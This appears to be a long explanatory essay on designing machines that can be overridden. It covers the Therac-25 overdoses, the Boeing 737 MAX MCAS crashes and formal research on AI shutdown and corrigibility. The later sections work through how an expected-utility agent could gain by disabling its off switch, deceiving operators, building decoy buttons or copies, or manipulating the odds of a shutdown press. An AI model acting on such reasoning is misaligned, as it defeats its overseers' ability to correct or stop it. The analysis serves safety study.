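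The operators' confidence came from experience. At one clinic a therapist counted an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Operators could press "P" to resume treatment with the same settings up to five times before the machine required a full reset. The operator in Tyler testified that malfunctions hardly ever concerned the patient's safety, and that her instructors had spoken of "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose virtually impossible. Pressing the key was reasonable given what she knew, but her experience with harmless pauses had not prepared her to recognize the dangerous one, which looked the same on her screen.

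Others had already asked for changes that would have helped. In November 1985 Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to make dose-rate malfunctions end the treatment, so that an operator could no longer continue by pressing a key. AECL instead reduced the number of permitted retries from five to three. A consultant for the Hamilton clinic had recommended a separate device to verify the turntable's position, but AECL did not fit one until after the sixth overdose. *Therac-25 Accidents* (2024), a medical physicist's account of the two deaths in Tyler, also blames the machine's failure to shut down permanently after detecting that something was very wrong.

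All of this can fairly be called human failure, since a programmer made mistakes, managers ignored warnings and a company denied what its customers were telling it. Leveson and Turner don't dispute this, but they point out that almost any cause of an accident other than worn-out hardware counts as human error, and even worn-out hardware may reflect poor maintenance. The label therefore gives a designer little to work with. The specific error also matters. People at AECL and in the hospitals relied on the program being right, and the machine had too little protection for when the program was wrong.

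### The circuit that stops the beam

AECL's first remedy was a letter in April 1986 telling hospitals to remove the cap of the up-arrow key and tape its contacts open so that operators could not edit a prescription. The FDA objected that the letter did not describe the defect or its dangers. AECL and the FDA were still discussing plans for a fuller repair when the counter fault injured the second patient in Yakima.

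After that accident, the FDA concluded that software alone could not assure the machine's safety. In February 1987, the American and Canadian authorities had AECL advise hospitals to stop using it for routine treatment, advice that stood until August. American hospitals could still use it for patients whose need outweighed the risk, because taking a cancer treatment machine out of use also harms patients.

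The final repair corrected both faults and ensured that any dose-related interruption ended the treatment. It replaced the cryptic codes with readable messages and added a foot switch that the operator had to hold down while certain parts of the machine moved. The most important addition was a hardware circuit that could stop the beam after a single unsafe pulse.

The machine produced its beam in rapid pulses. The new circuit compared the signal from the ion chambers with a fixed threshold and, if one pulse exceeded it, blocked the trigger for the next. Only administrative staff could reset the circuit. It would work whether the excessive pulse resulted from fast typing, an overflowing counter or an error that nobody had yet found.

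The principle is that protection must not depend on the component it guards against. A software check on the turntable gives little protection if the most likely cause of a wrong position is an error in the same software. An independent interlock also means designers don't have to predict every error, just as a lifeboat is useful whatever caused the ship to sink. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a paper on system safety, makes this point about ships, where designers can limit the harm from a sinking without predicting all its causes.

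The Therac-20 provides unusually good evidence for the principle. Students at a radiation therapy school in Chicago trained on one, and whenever a new class started, the machine blew fuses and tripped breakers, sometimes three times a week. The trouble then disappeared for months. After the accidents in Tyler, the school's physicist, Frank Borger, found that new students edited prescriptions in odd ways and that certain sequences set off the same error that had killed two men in Texas. On the Therac-20, protective circuits kept the beam from coming on. This unplanned comparison is close to the experiment an engineer would want, because the Therac-20 and Therac-25 shared the error but only the Therac-20 had hardware protection.

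Some hospitals had added their own safeguards without waiting for AECL. A clinic in Vancouver had installed an interlock that checked the current in the electron gun. AECL called it redundant, although it was meant as a backup in case the machine's own safeguards failed.

The new circuit was independent of the software, but both relied on the ion chambers, so they could fail together. No ion chamber sits in the beam when the turntable is at the mirror position. The repair therefore included a separate interlock to keep the beam off whenever the turntable was there or between positions.

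The hazard also suited this kind of protection because the designers could measure the dangerous state as a single quantity and make the machine safe by turning off the beam. Most importantly, the Therac-25 had no goals, so its errors were not directed around the interlock. The accidents are strong evidence against relying on foreseeability and timely detection, but they are not evidence about non-resistance, because the machine never acted to prevent or undo a shutdown.

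After the repair, Edward Miller, the FDA official responsible for enforcing standards, could not say "with absolute certainty" that the reviewers had found every dangerous error in the software, according to Leveson and Turner. But he was confident that the new safety features would prevent another catastrophe even if errors remained.

### Reliability and safety

A reliable machine rarely fails to do its job, while a safe machine doesn't cause unacceptable harm. In *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her 1995 book *Safeware*, Leveson argues that AECL confused the two. The software had worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and the company took this record as proof that it was safe. Six overdoses in, say, 20,000 treatments would mean that the machine gave a proper dose more than 99.9 per cent of the time. That would make it reliable but not safe, because an overdose could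 kill.

The Chicago machine, by contrast, broke down several times a week when beginners used it, but it never burned a patient. *Is There a Direct Correlation Between Reliability & Safety?* quotes Leveson's later statement that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety".

"Highly reliable" is a slightly generous description of the Therac-25 software, because the machine stopped often. It fits the software's record on dangerous errors better than its overall record. The many small failures made the rare large one more dangerous, because operators learned to ignore the messages. Designers who want people to respond to an alarm therefore have a safety reason to prevent false ones.

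The distinction also explains why AECL was wrong to be reassured by its reuse of old code. Some of the routines had run on the Therac-20 without hurting anybody, but only because that machine's interlocks masked an error in them. When the company moved the code to a machine without those interlocks, the same error went from being a nuisance to being lethal. Leveson concludes that safety is a property of the whole system in which software runs, not of the software alone.

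Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson (2017) found in *The Therac-25* that many of the lessons had not been learned. Engineers still often replaced standard hardware backups and interlocks with software in medical devices, aircraft, nuclear power plants and weapons. Where they kept the hardware, they often put it under software control, which defeats much of its purpose. She reported that in every software accident she had investigated or read about, someone had used a probabilistic assessment to persuade decision makers that the accident could not occur.

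People who study accidents see the assessments that turned out to be wrong and have no comparable list of those that were right, so that last observation is less damning than it sounds. As an alternative, Leveson proposes the US Navy's submarine safety program, which accepts only verifiable evidence and does not allow probabilities about the future. The Navy had lost no submarine in the program in 54 years, after losing one every three years on average before it began. The record is impressive, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the rule about evidence.

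Leveson considers the Therac-25 unusual because programming errors caused at least some of its overdoses. Almost all the other software accidents she knew of came from mistakes in the requirements, which describe what the software should do. In such accidents, the code may contain no errors, and testing it against the requirements will only confirm that it does what its designers mistakenly asked for.

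## The Boeing 737 MAX and the pilot's override

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing all 346 people on board. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. On both flights, software that adjusted the aircraft's tail received a false reading from one sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. This was close to the kind of accident Leveson considers typical, because the software responded to the reading as Boeing had designed it to. But unlike the Therac-25's operators, the pilots could feel that something was wrong, and they had switches that would stop the software from moving the tail. When Boeing judged the software safe, it had relied on pilots to respond correctly.

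### What MCAS did

The MAX was a new version of an older 737, with larger engines. During development, Boeing found that the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose back down. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), Boeing did this mainly to meet the rules on how an airliner must handle. The reviewers came from NASA, nine foreign aviation authorities and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft.

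MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. A pilot raises or lowers the nose by pulling or pushing the control column, which moves hinged panels on the stabiliser. To hold the nose steady without constantly pulling or pushing, the pilot can trim the aircraft by tilting the whole stabiliser. If the stabiliser is at the wrong angle, the pilot has to keep pulling or pushing the column to counteract it.

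MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps (wing panels extended for take-off and landing) retracted. When the angle of attack appeared too high, it tilted the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second. Originally, MCAS operated only at high speeds and could move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, a movement that took about nine seconds.

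This history comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The staff harshly criticized both Boeing and the FAA, but they took many of the details from Boeing's own documents.

The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one per flight. These sensors are exposed to birds and ground equipment, and CNN found at least 216 reports to the FAA since 2004 of sensors that had failed or needed attention. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether a single faulty sensor could mislead MCAS. When the subject came up again the following June, another engineer answered, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down immediately if its data were faulty.

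Pilots had two main ways to override MCAS:

- Thumb switches on the control wheel stopped the movement or reversed it. But if the angle-of-attack reading was still too high five seconds after the pilot had finished trimming, MCAS started again.
- Two cutout switches between the pilots disconnected the electric motor that moved the stabiliser. The crew then had to trim by turning a wheel by hand.

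The thumb switches moved the stabiliser at only 0.2 degrees per second with the flaps up, so a pilot needed 12.5 seconds to reverse a full activation. A pilot who trimmed for six seconds after each activation would recover 1.2 of the 2.5 degrees each time, leaving the stabiliser 2.6 degrees out of place after two activations.

MCAS therefore failed on non-resistance, because it undid the pilot's correction, much as a supervisor program undoes a shutdown. Its resistance was limited, since a crew that recognised the problem could stop it with the cutout switches.

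### The four-second assumption

Before the FAA approves an airliner, the manufacturer must consider how each system might fail and rate the result as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. A worse rating requires stronger protection. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, meaning that it might reduce the pilots' control or add to their workload. The House committee notes that this rating did not require a second sensor. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out the design, because FAA guidance does not allow the failure of a single component to cause a catastrophe.

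Boeing could choose the milder rating because it expected pilots to deal with the failure. It made four assumptions, all consistent with FAA rules and guidance:

- Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it by using the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would act immediately to relieve any heavy force on the column, for example by trimming.
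- Pilots would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

The FAA's guidance for test flights often allowed pilots one second to recognise a failure and three more to react. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, manufacturers seem to have treated these figures as predictions of how quickly ordinary crews would respond. In four seconds, MCAS could move the stabiliser by just over one degree, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome.

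The reviewers found no studies to support the FAA's figures. A test pilot knows which failure is coming and what to do about it, while an airline pilot on an ordinary flight expects no failure. In a NASA study, working airline pilots took substantially longer to respond than the guidance allowed, even when they expected the event.

In November 2012 two Boeing test pilots tried a runaway stabiliser in a simulator. The first reacted in about four seconds, with help from the other crew member. The second took more than ten seconds to use the cutout switch and judged the result catastrophic, because he could not stop the aircraft from going too fast. An engineer asked colleagues whether they should assume that some pilots would be too slow. Boeing cited the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House committee found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA.

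A test with two pilots cannot show how most crews would respond. This one also involved a tightening turn rather than a climb after take-off, and Boeing later changed MCAS considerably. But one of the two professional test pilots failed, which was a good reason to test more pilots.

For manoeuvres outside normal flight, such as that turn, Boeing gave an unwanted activation the more serious rating of hazardous, which meant its probability could be no more than one in 10 million. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had factored in a one-in-1,000 chance of the aircraft being in that part of its flight range, so the system itself could fail as often as once in 10,000. The reviewers did not consider this standard practice.

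The simulator tests were also easier than a real failure. Boeing made the stabiliser move as MCAS would move it, but did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause the movement. A false angle-of-attack reading also sets off other warnings, so the test pilots faced one clear symptom, while an airline crew would face several.

Boeing's engineers also considered repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed the crew would fully retrim the aircraft each time. One engineer wrote in June 2016 that a pilot "could fight the MCAS input and over time find themselves in a large mistrim". He mentioned this as an exception to his view that the matter was not a safety issue. Participants in a meeting two days later decided against redesigning MCAS to handle false readings.

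### The accident flights

The Lion Air aircraft had nearly the same emergency on its previous flight, with a different crew. The left sensor read about 20 degrees too high. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, came on at take-off and stayed on. The captain's instruments showed a lower speed and altitude than the first officer's. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds.

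The pilots trimmed the aircraft back several times before they noticed that it was trimming itself. The captain then cut the trim motor with the cutout switches, turned it back on, and cut it again when the problem returned. The crew trimmed with the hand wheel for the rest of the flight and landed safely. The captain reported several warnings to an engineer, but the aircraft went back into service. Indonesian investigators later said that Lion Air should have grounded it, according to the South China Morning Post's *Indonesia's Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX*.

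On flight 610 the same warnings began at take-off. The crew asked air traffic control for their altitude and speed because they could not trust their instruments. MCAS activated when they retracted the flaps, and they trimmed against it. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS off, though they probably did not realise why. After they retracted the flaps again, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered it each time with the thumb switches, but the last few corrections were too small, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

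The effort needed to hold the nose up could grow quickly. The House committee recounts that when Indonesian investigators let MCAS activate twice in a simulator without correcting it, the control column became "too heavy" to move.

The Lion Air crew responded to each movement separately for minutes but did not switch off the motor that was causing them all, so their reaction time was not their main problem. The four-second figure is based on the assumption that a pilot who notices the movement will also understand it.

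Nine days after the accident, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual. The agency described what a false angle-of-attack reading could do and told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off.

The Ethiopian Airlines crew did use the switches. Their left sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right, and they had the same stick shaker and conflicting instruments, along with a general caution alert. MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds. About three seconds after it stopped, the captain began to trim the nose back up but only partly corrected the movement. He fully countered the next activation. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and flipped them.

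The aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. With the motor off, they could correct the stabiliser only with the hand wheel, which gets harder to turn as the aircraft flies faster or further out of trim. Boeing's engineers tested the design in a simulator that did not reproduce these forces. About 32 seconds before impact, the crew appear to have turned the motor back on and trimmed nose-up twice, very briefly. Five seconds later MCAS activated again, and the nose went down.

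Wiener had worried that people would not know when to turn off a fast machine until it was too late. This crew did turn it off, but that did not return the stabiliser to its earlier position. To recover easily, they had to trim back fully with the thumb switches before cutting the motor. The override worked only if a crew used it early and in the right order.

### Too many alerts

The pilots' responses differed across the three flights, and none matched Boeing's assumptions. The NTSB concluded that these assumptions did not adequately account for the effect of multiple alerts. Each alert may suggest a different checklist, and the crew must decide which to follow while flying the aircraft. Research cited by the NTSB shows that competing alarms can narrow people's attention and make them slower to choose the most urgent action.

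Airbus had this problem too. In 2009 an Air France A330 crashed into the Atlantic after the probes that measure its speed became blocked. French investigators found that the crew could not quickly diagnose the cause or find the right procedure from the sequence of failure messages.

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019:

1. Make Boeing consider every alert that might accompany a failure where it had assumed an immediate and correct response from MAX pilots, and improve the design, procedures or training where needed.
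2. Require the same of manufacturers for all other airliners certified in the United States.
3. Tell foreign regulators about the problem and encourage them to check their own processes.
4. Develop reliable methods for testing assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures.
5. Write those methods into the certification rules, and reconsider the assumptions that existing guidance allows.
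6. Develop design standards for diagnostic tools that show pilots which failure matters most.
7. Require airliners to have such tools.

In *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX*, his Senate testimony as NTSB chairman, Sumwalt (2019) noted that the Indonesian investigators had repeated all seven and added 25 of their own.

The NTSB still allowed manufacturers to count on pilots if they tested what pilots would do. Members of the Joint Authorities Technical Review went further and wanted designers to first remove a hazard or limit it through the design itself, then add warnings, and only then rely on procedures and training. Boeing's own instructions for safe design set out much the same order, but the company had relied mainly on pilots in the case of MCAS.

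### People as the backup

Decades before Boeing designed the MAX, psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explained why people make a poor backup for automatic systems. Designers often automate tasks because they consider people unreliable, but they leave operators the tasks that are too hard to automate. Operators therefore face the hardest interventions with the least practice, because the machine handles the ordinary cases they would have learned from. People are also bad at watching closely for long when almost nothing happens. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators rarely have to step in.

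Her argument about watching only partly fits these accidents. MCAS activated only while a pilot was flying by hand, so nobody was idly monitoring an autopilot. But her argument does help explain the assumed reaction time of three seconds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review traced that figure to guidance from 1968, when crews constantly watched their autopilots, and doubted that crews still did so now that autopilots were more reliable.

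Her argument about practice fits better. Most MAX pilots could not have practised for an MCAS failure, because Boeing had not told them MCAS existed. On 30 March 2016, a few hours after its managers approved the more powerful version, Boeing asked the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The company's chief technical pilot assured the FAA that MCAS activated only far outside normal flight. The House committee could not establish whether he knew about the more powerful version. The FAA agreed to the omission, so pilots did not receive information they would have needed to act as the main safeguard.

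Human override is still useful, because pilots prevent many accidents that no designer foresaw. But Bainbridge's argument implies that a designer who counts on an override should find out whether ordinary operators can use it under realistic conditions. The same difficulty applies to laws that require human oversight of AI.

### Would better-trained crews have coped?

Some people blame the crashes largely on the crews. They can point out that the thumb switches could stop MCAS at any time, and that the cutout switches were part of an established procedure for a runaway stabiliser. The Lion Air crew controlled the aircraft for several minutes, so they would probably have survived if they had trimmed it and then cut power to the stabiliser motor. The crew on the aircraft's previous flight cut the power and were able to land.

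The Indonesian investigators also found fault with the pilots, listing their errors along with poor maintenance and shortcomings in design and certification (Creedy, 2019, *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*). But they found that nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly to a malfunction of this system (Euronews, 2019). This finding supports the case for better training, but it also makes Boeing partly responsible for the lack of it.

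The successful flight is weaker evidence than it appears. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise a runaway stabiliser at once, but this crew did not. They countered several activations before turning off the stabiliser motor, and the captain turned it back on before he was sure. They did well, but they needed much more than four seconds.

The Ethiopian flight is the best evidence against blaming the crews, because it came four months after the FAA issued its instructions. The pilots found and used the right switches but still lost control. A defender of the training view could reply that they should have trimmed back fully first and then left the motor off, as the instructions said. More practice might well have saved them. But by then the procedure required them to do several things correctly while the column shook and the instruments disagreed.

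Better training would probably have saved some crews, but a manufacturer has to consider every crew that will fly its aircraft. If nine in ten crews could cope with a false reading, one in ten such readings would still destroy an airliner. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) quotes Jeffrey Guzzetti, a former head of the FAA's accident investigation division, as saying the Indonesian report confirmed that Boeing failed to ensure a safe design and that the FAA failed to catch the problem.

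### The redesign

Regulators grounded the MAX after the second crash. In October 2019 Boeing described three changes to MCAS, along with new manuals and training. The changes resembled features of an earlier MCAS that Boeing had built for a US Air Force refuelling tanker.

| | Original MAX | Air Force tanker | Redesigned MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One at a time | At least two | Both must agree |
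| Activations | Repeated | Once | Once for a false reading |
| Effect of pulling the column | Did not switch MCAS off | Switches MCAS off | Can always overcome MCAS |

In the original design, one faulty sensor could start a cycle that continued until the pilots understood it and cut the motor. In the new design, a faulty sensor's reading conflicts with the working sensor's, so MCAS does not activate. The crew still have to deal with the stick shaker and conflicting instruments, but the aircraft does not keep pushing its nose down. If both sensors give the same false reading, MCAS may activate once, and the pilot can still hold the nose up by pulling on the column, as he would do anyway. A crew that is slow to work through its checklists is therefore in much less danger.

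The changes make a repeat of the conditions of the Lion Air accident much less likely. Boeing's claim that they would prevent those conditions from ever happening again is too strong, because two similar sensors can fail together. On the Air France flight, for example, several speed probes became blocked.

The redesign also relies on the aircraft being able to fly safely without MCAS. Boeing had rated the loss of MCAS as a minor failure, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review noted nothing unsafe when its members flew tight high-speed turns without it in a simulator, though their testing was limited. MCAS could therefore be shut off safely in flight, although the aircraft as a whole could not. If an aircraft needed such a system to stay in the air, designers would need at least three sensors, because a disagreement between two shows that one is wrong but not which one.

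## Mathematical models of a machine that accepts shutdown

MCAS undid the pilots' corrections because Boeing's engineers had programmed it to start again after five seconds, and they could fix the fault by changing that rule. Resistance would be harder to fix in a machine that chooses its actions by their expected results and can reach its own off switch. Computer scientists and philosophers have used simple mathematical models, mostly since 2015, to study whether a designer can give such a machine a goal that makes it useful without also giving it a reason to interfere with the switch. The models deal almost only with non-resistance, because the researchers assume that the switch works and that somebody is ready to press it.

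### Why a goal can be a reason to resist

Samuel's account of subsidiary intentions allowed for a machine that resists being turned off without having a will of its own. In 2008 the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that most goals would give a machine a reason to resist, because it will usually achieve more by staying on. The computer scientist Stuart Russell put this more briefly as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", which Thornley (2024) quotes in *The shutdown problem*.

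Utility is a number that measures how well an outcome meets the machine's goal. Expected utility is the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and the machine picks the action with the highest expected utility. To put the argument into numbers, suppose that running has a utility of 10 for the machine and shutdown has a utility of 0. The operators have a 0.1 chance of shutting it down, and disabling the switch would take time and effort that reduce its utility by 0.5.

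- If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect (0.9 × 10) + (0.1 × 0) = 9.
- If it disables the switch, it gets 10 − 0.5 = 9.5.

The machine therefore disables the switch, and would give up any amount below 1 to do so. In this literature, "prefers" and "wants" describe a pattern of choices, and Thornley invites readers who dislike the words to say that the machine acts as if it wants something.

The example also shows that the argument holds only if the machine knows about the switch, can reach it, and has nothing in its goal that counts against tampering. Thornley says that MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, meets neither of the first two conditions, so people can shut it down whatever its goal. A designer's natural response to the third is to add a penalty for tampering. With a penalty of 5, disabling the switch yields 4.5, and the machine leaves it alone.

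The machine still does better if the operators never press the switch, so it can gain by stopping them in any way the penalty doesn't cover, such as persuading them that all is well. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues compare the penalty to fitting a refrigerating element in a toaster that burns the bread. They would prefer a machine that has no reason to search for such methods.

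### Corrigibility and compensation

Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, and their co-author Stuart Armstrong worked at Oxford. They gave the name "corrigible" to a machine that accepts correction and shutdown and does not try to prevent or cause them. More exactly, they required at least four things of it:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
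- It does not manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage.
- It preserves their ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds other systems.

Designing a machine to accept shutdown is attractive partly because it looks like a smaller task than teaching the machine everything people value. Nayebi (2026) calls it a more "universally neutral" target for safety, since such a machine can start with mistaken goals and still be corrected.

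Soares and colleagues then tried to write a utility function for one part of this, obedience to a shutdown button. They examined Armstrong's idea, usually called utility indifference, most closely. On shutdown, the machine receives as much utility as it would have expected from continuing to run. In the example, shutdown is now also worth 10. Leaving the switch alone yields (0.9 × 10) + (0.1 × 10) = 10 and disabling it still yields 9.5, so the machine leaves it alone.

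Soares and colleagues prove in general that too little compensation for shutdown gives the machine a reason to prevent it, and too much gives it a reason to cause it. In this example, with a penalty of 0.5 for tampering with the switch, the machine gains by disabling the switch if the compensation is below 5. If the compensation is 12, leaving the switch alone yields 10.2 but pressing it yields 11.5, so the machine shuts itself down. If it couldn't reach the button, it might do damage to make the operators press it. Any compensation between 5 and about 10.6 avoids both problems. This range narrows as the penalty shrinks, and with no penalty only 10 works.

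A designer can't fix the compensation in advance, because the machine's prospects change while it works. Armstrong's method keeps recalculating it so that the machine expects to do equally well whether or not someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove that a machine built this way shuts down when it observes that someone has pressed the button, and that it won't accept even a small loss to change the probability of a press.

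The second result is the method's aim but also its main defect. If the switch is broken and repairing it would lower the machine's score from 10 to 9.9, the machine leaves it broken. Soares and colleagues give the example of a machine that writes the control software for heavy construction equipment. It will not accept the slightest inconvenience to make the equipment stop when someone presses the button, no matter how bad the result would be, because the method compensates it for any loss it suffers on shutdown.

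They illustrate another defect in the method with a coin toss. The machine gets a utility of 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected utility is 5 if it only watches. Now suppose it can build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so a machine that is still running always gets 10. The method sets the compensation for shutdown equal to the expected utility of a machine that is still running, so the compensation is also 10. Building the arm therefore raises the machine's expected utility from 5 to 10 without changing the coin.

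Soares and colleagues call this managing the news. They thought a different calculation might fix it. If the compensation after tails were what the machine would have received from the same coin toss without a press, it would be 0, and the arm would gain nothing. They considered the broken switch a harder problem, because a machine indifferent to shutdown has no reason to value a working switch.

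They also doubted that shutdown would be easy to define. A machine halfway through constructing a building might endanger people by stopping at once, which is again the problem of the safe state. *Human Control* (2023), by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, separates two things that are often conflated, using one variable for the machine's decision to obey and another for whether the machine and any subagents have actually shut down. If a main server obeyed but its copy kept working through the queue, only the first condition would be met.

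### Thornley's three theorems

The formulas Soares and colleagues tried had failed, but others might still work. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, asked whether the difficulty follows from more basic assumptions about how a machine chooses. He defines the shutdown problem as designing a powerful agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. This is narrower than corrigibility because it doesn't require the agent to repair a broken button.

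Thornley's first theorem links what an agent prefers to what it does. The agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Thornley assumes that these actions change only the probability of a press, and that the agent doesn't care about tampering in itself. He also assumes that the agent looks at least one step ahead, has consistent preferences and prefers a better chance of a better outcome. If such an agent prefers staying on to shutting down, it will reliably try to prevent the press, because doing so makes the outcome it prefers more likely and nothing else about the action matters to it. If it prefers shutting down, it will try to cause a press for the same reason.

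An agent could escape this theorem by having no preference either way. Thornley's second theorem limits how often a useful agent can do this. Suppose an agent can discover from 0 to 5 facts, in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer among runs of the same length. If it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short run and 3 in a long one, it must prefer 4 in a long run to 3 in a short one, because it prefers 4 in a long run to 3 in a long run. It can therefore be indifferent between any given short run and at most one long run. Of the 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run, at most 6 are ties, so the agent has a preference in at least 30.

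This depends on an assumption called completeness, which means that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

Thornley's third theorem shows that a patient agent can be willing to sacrifice progress on its task to prevent shutdown. The first theorem assumes that tampering requires no such sacrifice, but real tampering takes time that the agent could spend on its task. Suppose the agent would rather find 101 facts in the second period than 50 in the first, as any reasonably patient agent should. Suppose also that, after finding 50 facts, it is indifferent between shutting down at once and spending an idle period before shutting down. It would then give up all 50 facts in the first period to prevent a shutdown that would stop it finding the 101. More patient agents will give up more, and patience is a large part of what makes an agent useful.

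Designers might instead train an agent to dislike tampering. Thornley doubts that this provides much assurance, for two reasons. First, the dislike may not be general enough. An agent that has learned not to block someone's path to the button might still build a decoy button or make a copy of itself that ignores the real one. Second, the dislike may not be strong enough, because after training the agent might meet an opportunity valuable enough to outweigh it. He argues that such training can be at most part of the solution.

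The theorems prove that a machine will resist shutdown if it satisfies all their conditions, so a designer who wants an agent that leaves the shutdown button alone has to make it violate at least one. Thornley looked for a condition that a useful agent could safely violate and found no clear case, though he thought violating completeness was worth exploring.

### An agent with no preference about its own running time

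People often violate completeness. Someone choosing between careers in law and music may be unable to rank them, even after the law salary rises by £100 a year. Decision theorists call this a preferential gap. It differs from indifference, because if she were exactly indifferent, the extra £100 would make her prefer law. Thornley proposes training an agent to have such gaps between runs of different lengths while keeping ordinary preferences between runs of the same length.

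*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained agents in gridworlds, small boards where an agent moves from square to square and collects coins. Stepping on a certain square makes the game longer. The researchers rewarded the agents for choosing at random between the short and the long game, and for collecting as many coins as possible in whichever they got. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

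The proposal works in the earlier example if the agent judges each length of run separately. Disabling the switch loses the agent 0.5 whether the run is long or short, so the agent leaves the switch alone. By the same reasoning, it won't give up 0.1 to repair a broken switch. Thornley's definition of the problem doesn't require the repair, but an operator would probably want it.

Thorstad objects that such agents give up too much performance. Suppose a game lasts two moves and the agent can extend it by three. An ordinary agent extends it and picks up an extra coin. The trained agent extends it only about half the time, and would do the same even if the longer game offered a thousand extra coins. Thorstad calls this loss a high safety tax. He compares the agent's reasoning to that of a man who argues that he shouldn't pay his taxes because he'll be better off with the money whether or not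 he goes to jail.

The comparison is partly right, because the agent does ignore its own influence over how long it runs, but its designers intended this. People who want to decide when a machine stops don't want it to weigh the coins it could collect by staying on. The objection is stronger where prolonging the run is part of the job. A delivery robot with no preference about its running time may have no reason to recharge its battery. The random choice is also a problem for the proposal, since an agent that extends its run half the time is hardly leaving the decision to its operators. The designers hope that an agent with no preference about how long it runs will not go to any trouble to change that, but a small gridworld is weak evidence that this will hold for an agent with access to a company's network.

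### Requests and catastrophes

Thorstad also disputes what the theorems show. He accepts Thornley's proofs but distinguishes what an agent prefers in general from what it prefers once somebody has asked it to stop. For example, when his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, it would rather eat it, but it drops it when told to.

In Thornley's model, the agent decides what to do about the shutdown button without having received any request. Thorstad adds a step in which a person may first request shutdown. The request can change the agent's choice in two ways. It is evidence that continuing may cause serious harm, so an agent that cares about the harm may now want to stop. It also makes tampering with the button an act of disobedience, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will not regard a history in which it obeys and one in which it disobeys as equally good.

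Thorstad, who is mainly interested in catastrophe, argues that an agent would have to care remarkably little about people to cause an existential catastrophe after they had emphatically warned it not to. His dog doesn't always do what he wants, he writes, "but he will not eat me", and he thinks an agent that doesn't always do what people want is likewise very different from one that would cause a catastrophe.

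This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the theorems alone make catastrophe likely. But it assumes an agent that cares to some extent about people's wishes, and Thornley worries that nobody can yet check whether training has produced one. Owners know how dogs behave because people have lived with them for thousands of years. The disagreement is partly about who has to prove what. Anyone who predicts catastrophe has to argue that machines will resist when it matters most, and Thorstad shows that this argument has gaps. But Thorstad doesn't try to show that a machine will not resist, which a designer who relies on always being able to stop it would need to do.

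### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which appeared the year after the paper on corrigibility, gives a mathematical version of the suggestion that a request to stop is evidence. The machine has a different kind of goal here, because it tries to maximise a person's utility but is unsure what her utility is. It can take a particular action and has three choices: act at once and bypass her, switch itself off, or tell her what it proposes and wait for her to let it proceed or switch it off.

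Let u be the value of the action to the person, with shutdown worth 0. If the machine acts at once, it can expect the average value of u, written E[u]. If it switches itself off, it gets 0. If it waits and the person is rational, she allows the action when u is positive and stops it when u is negative, so the result is whichever of u and 0 is larger. For every possible u, that is at least as good as u and at least as good as 0. The averages must therefore obey the same rule:

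E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0)

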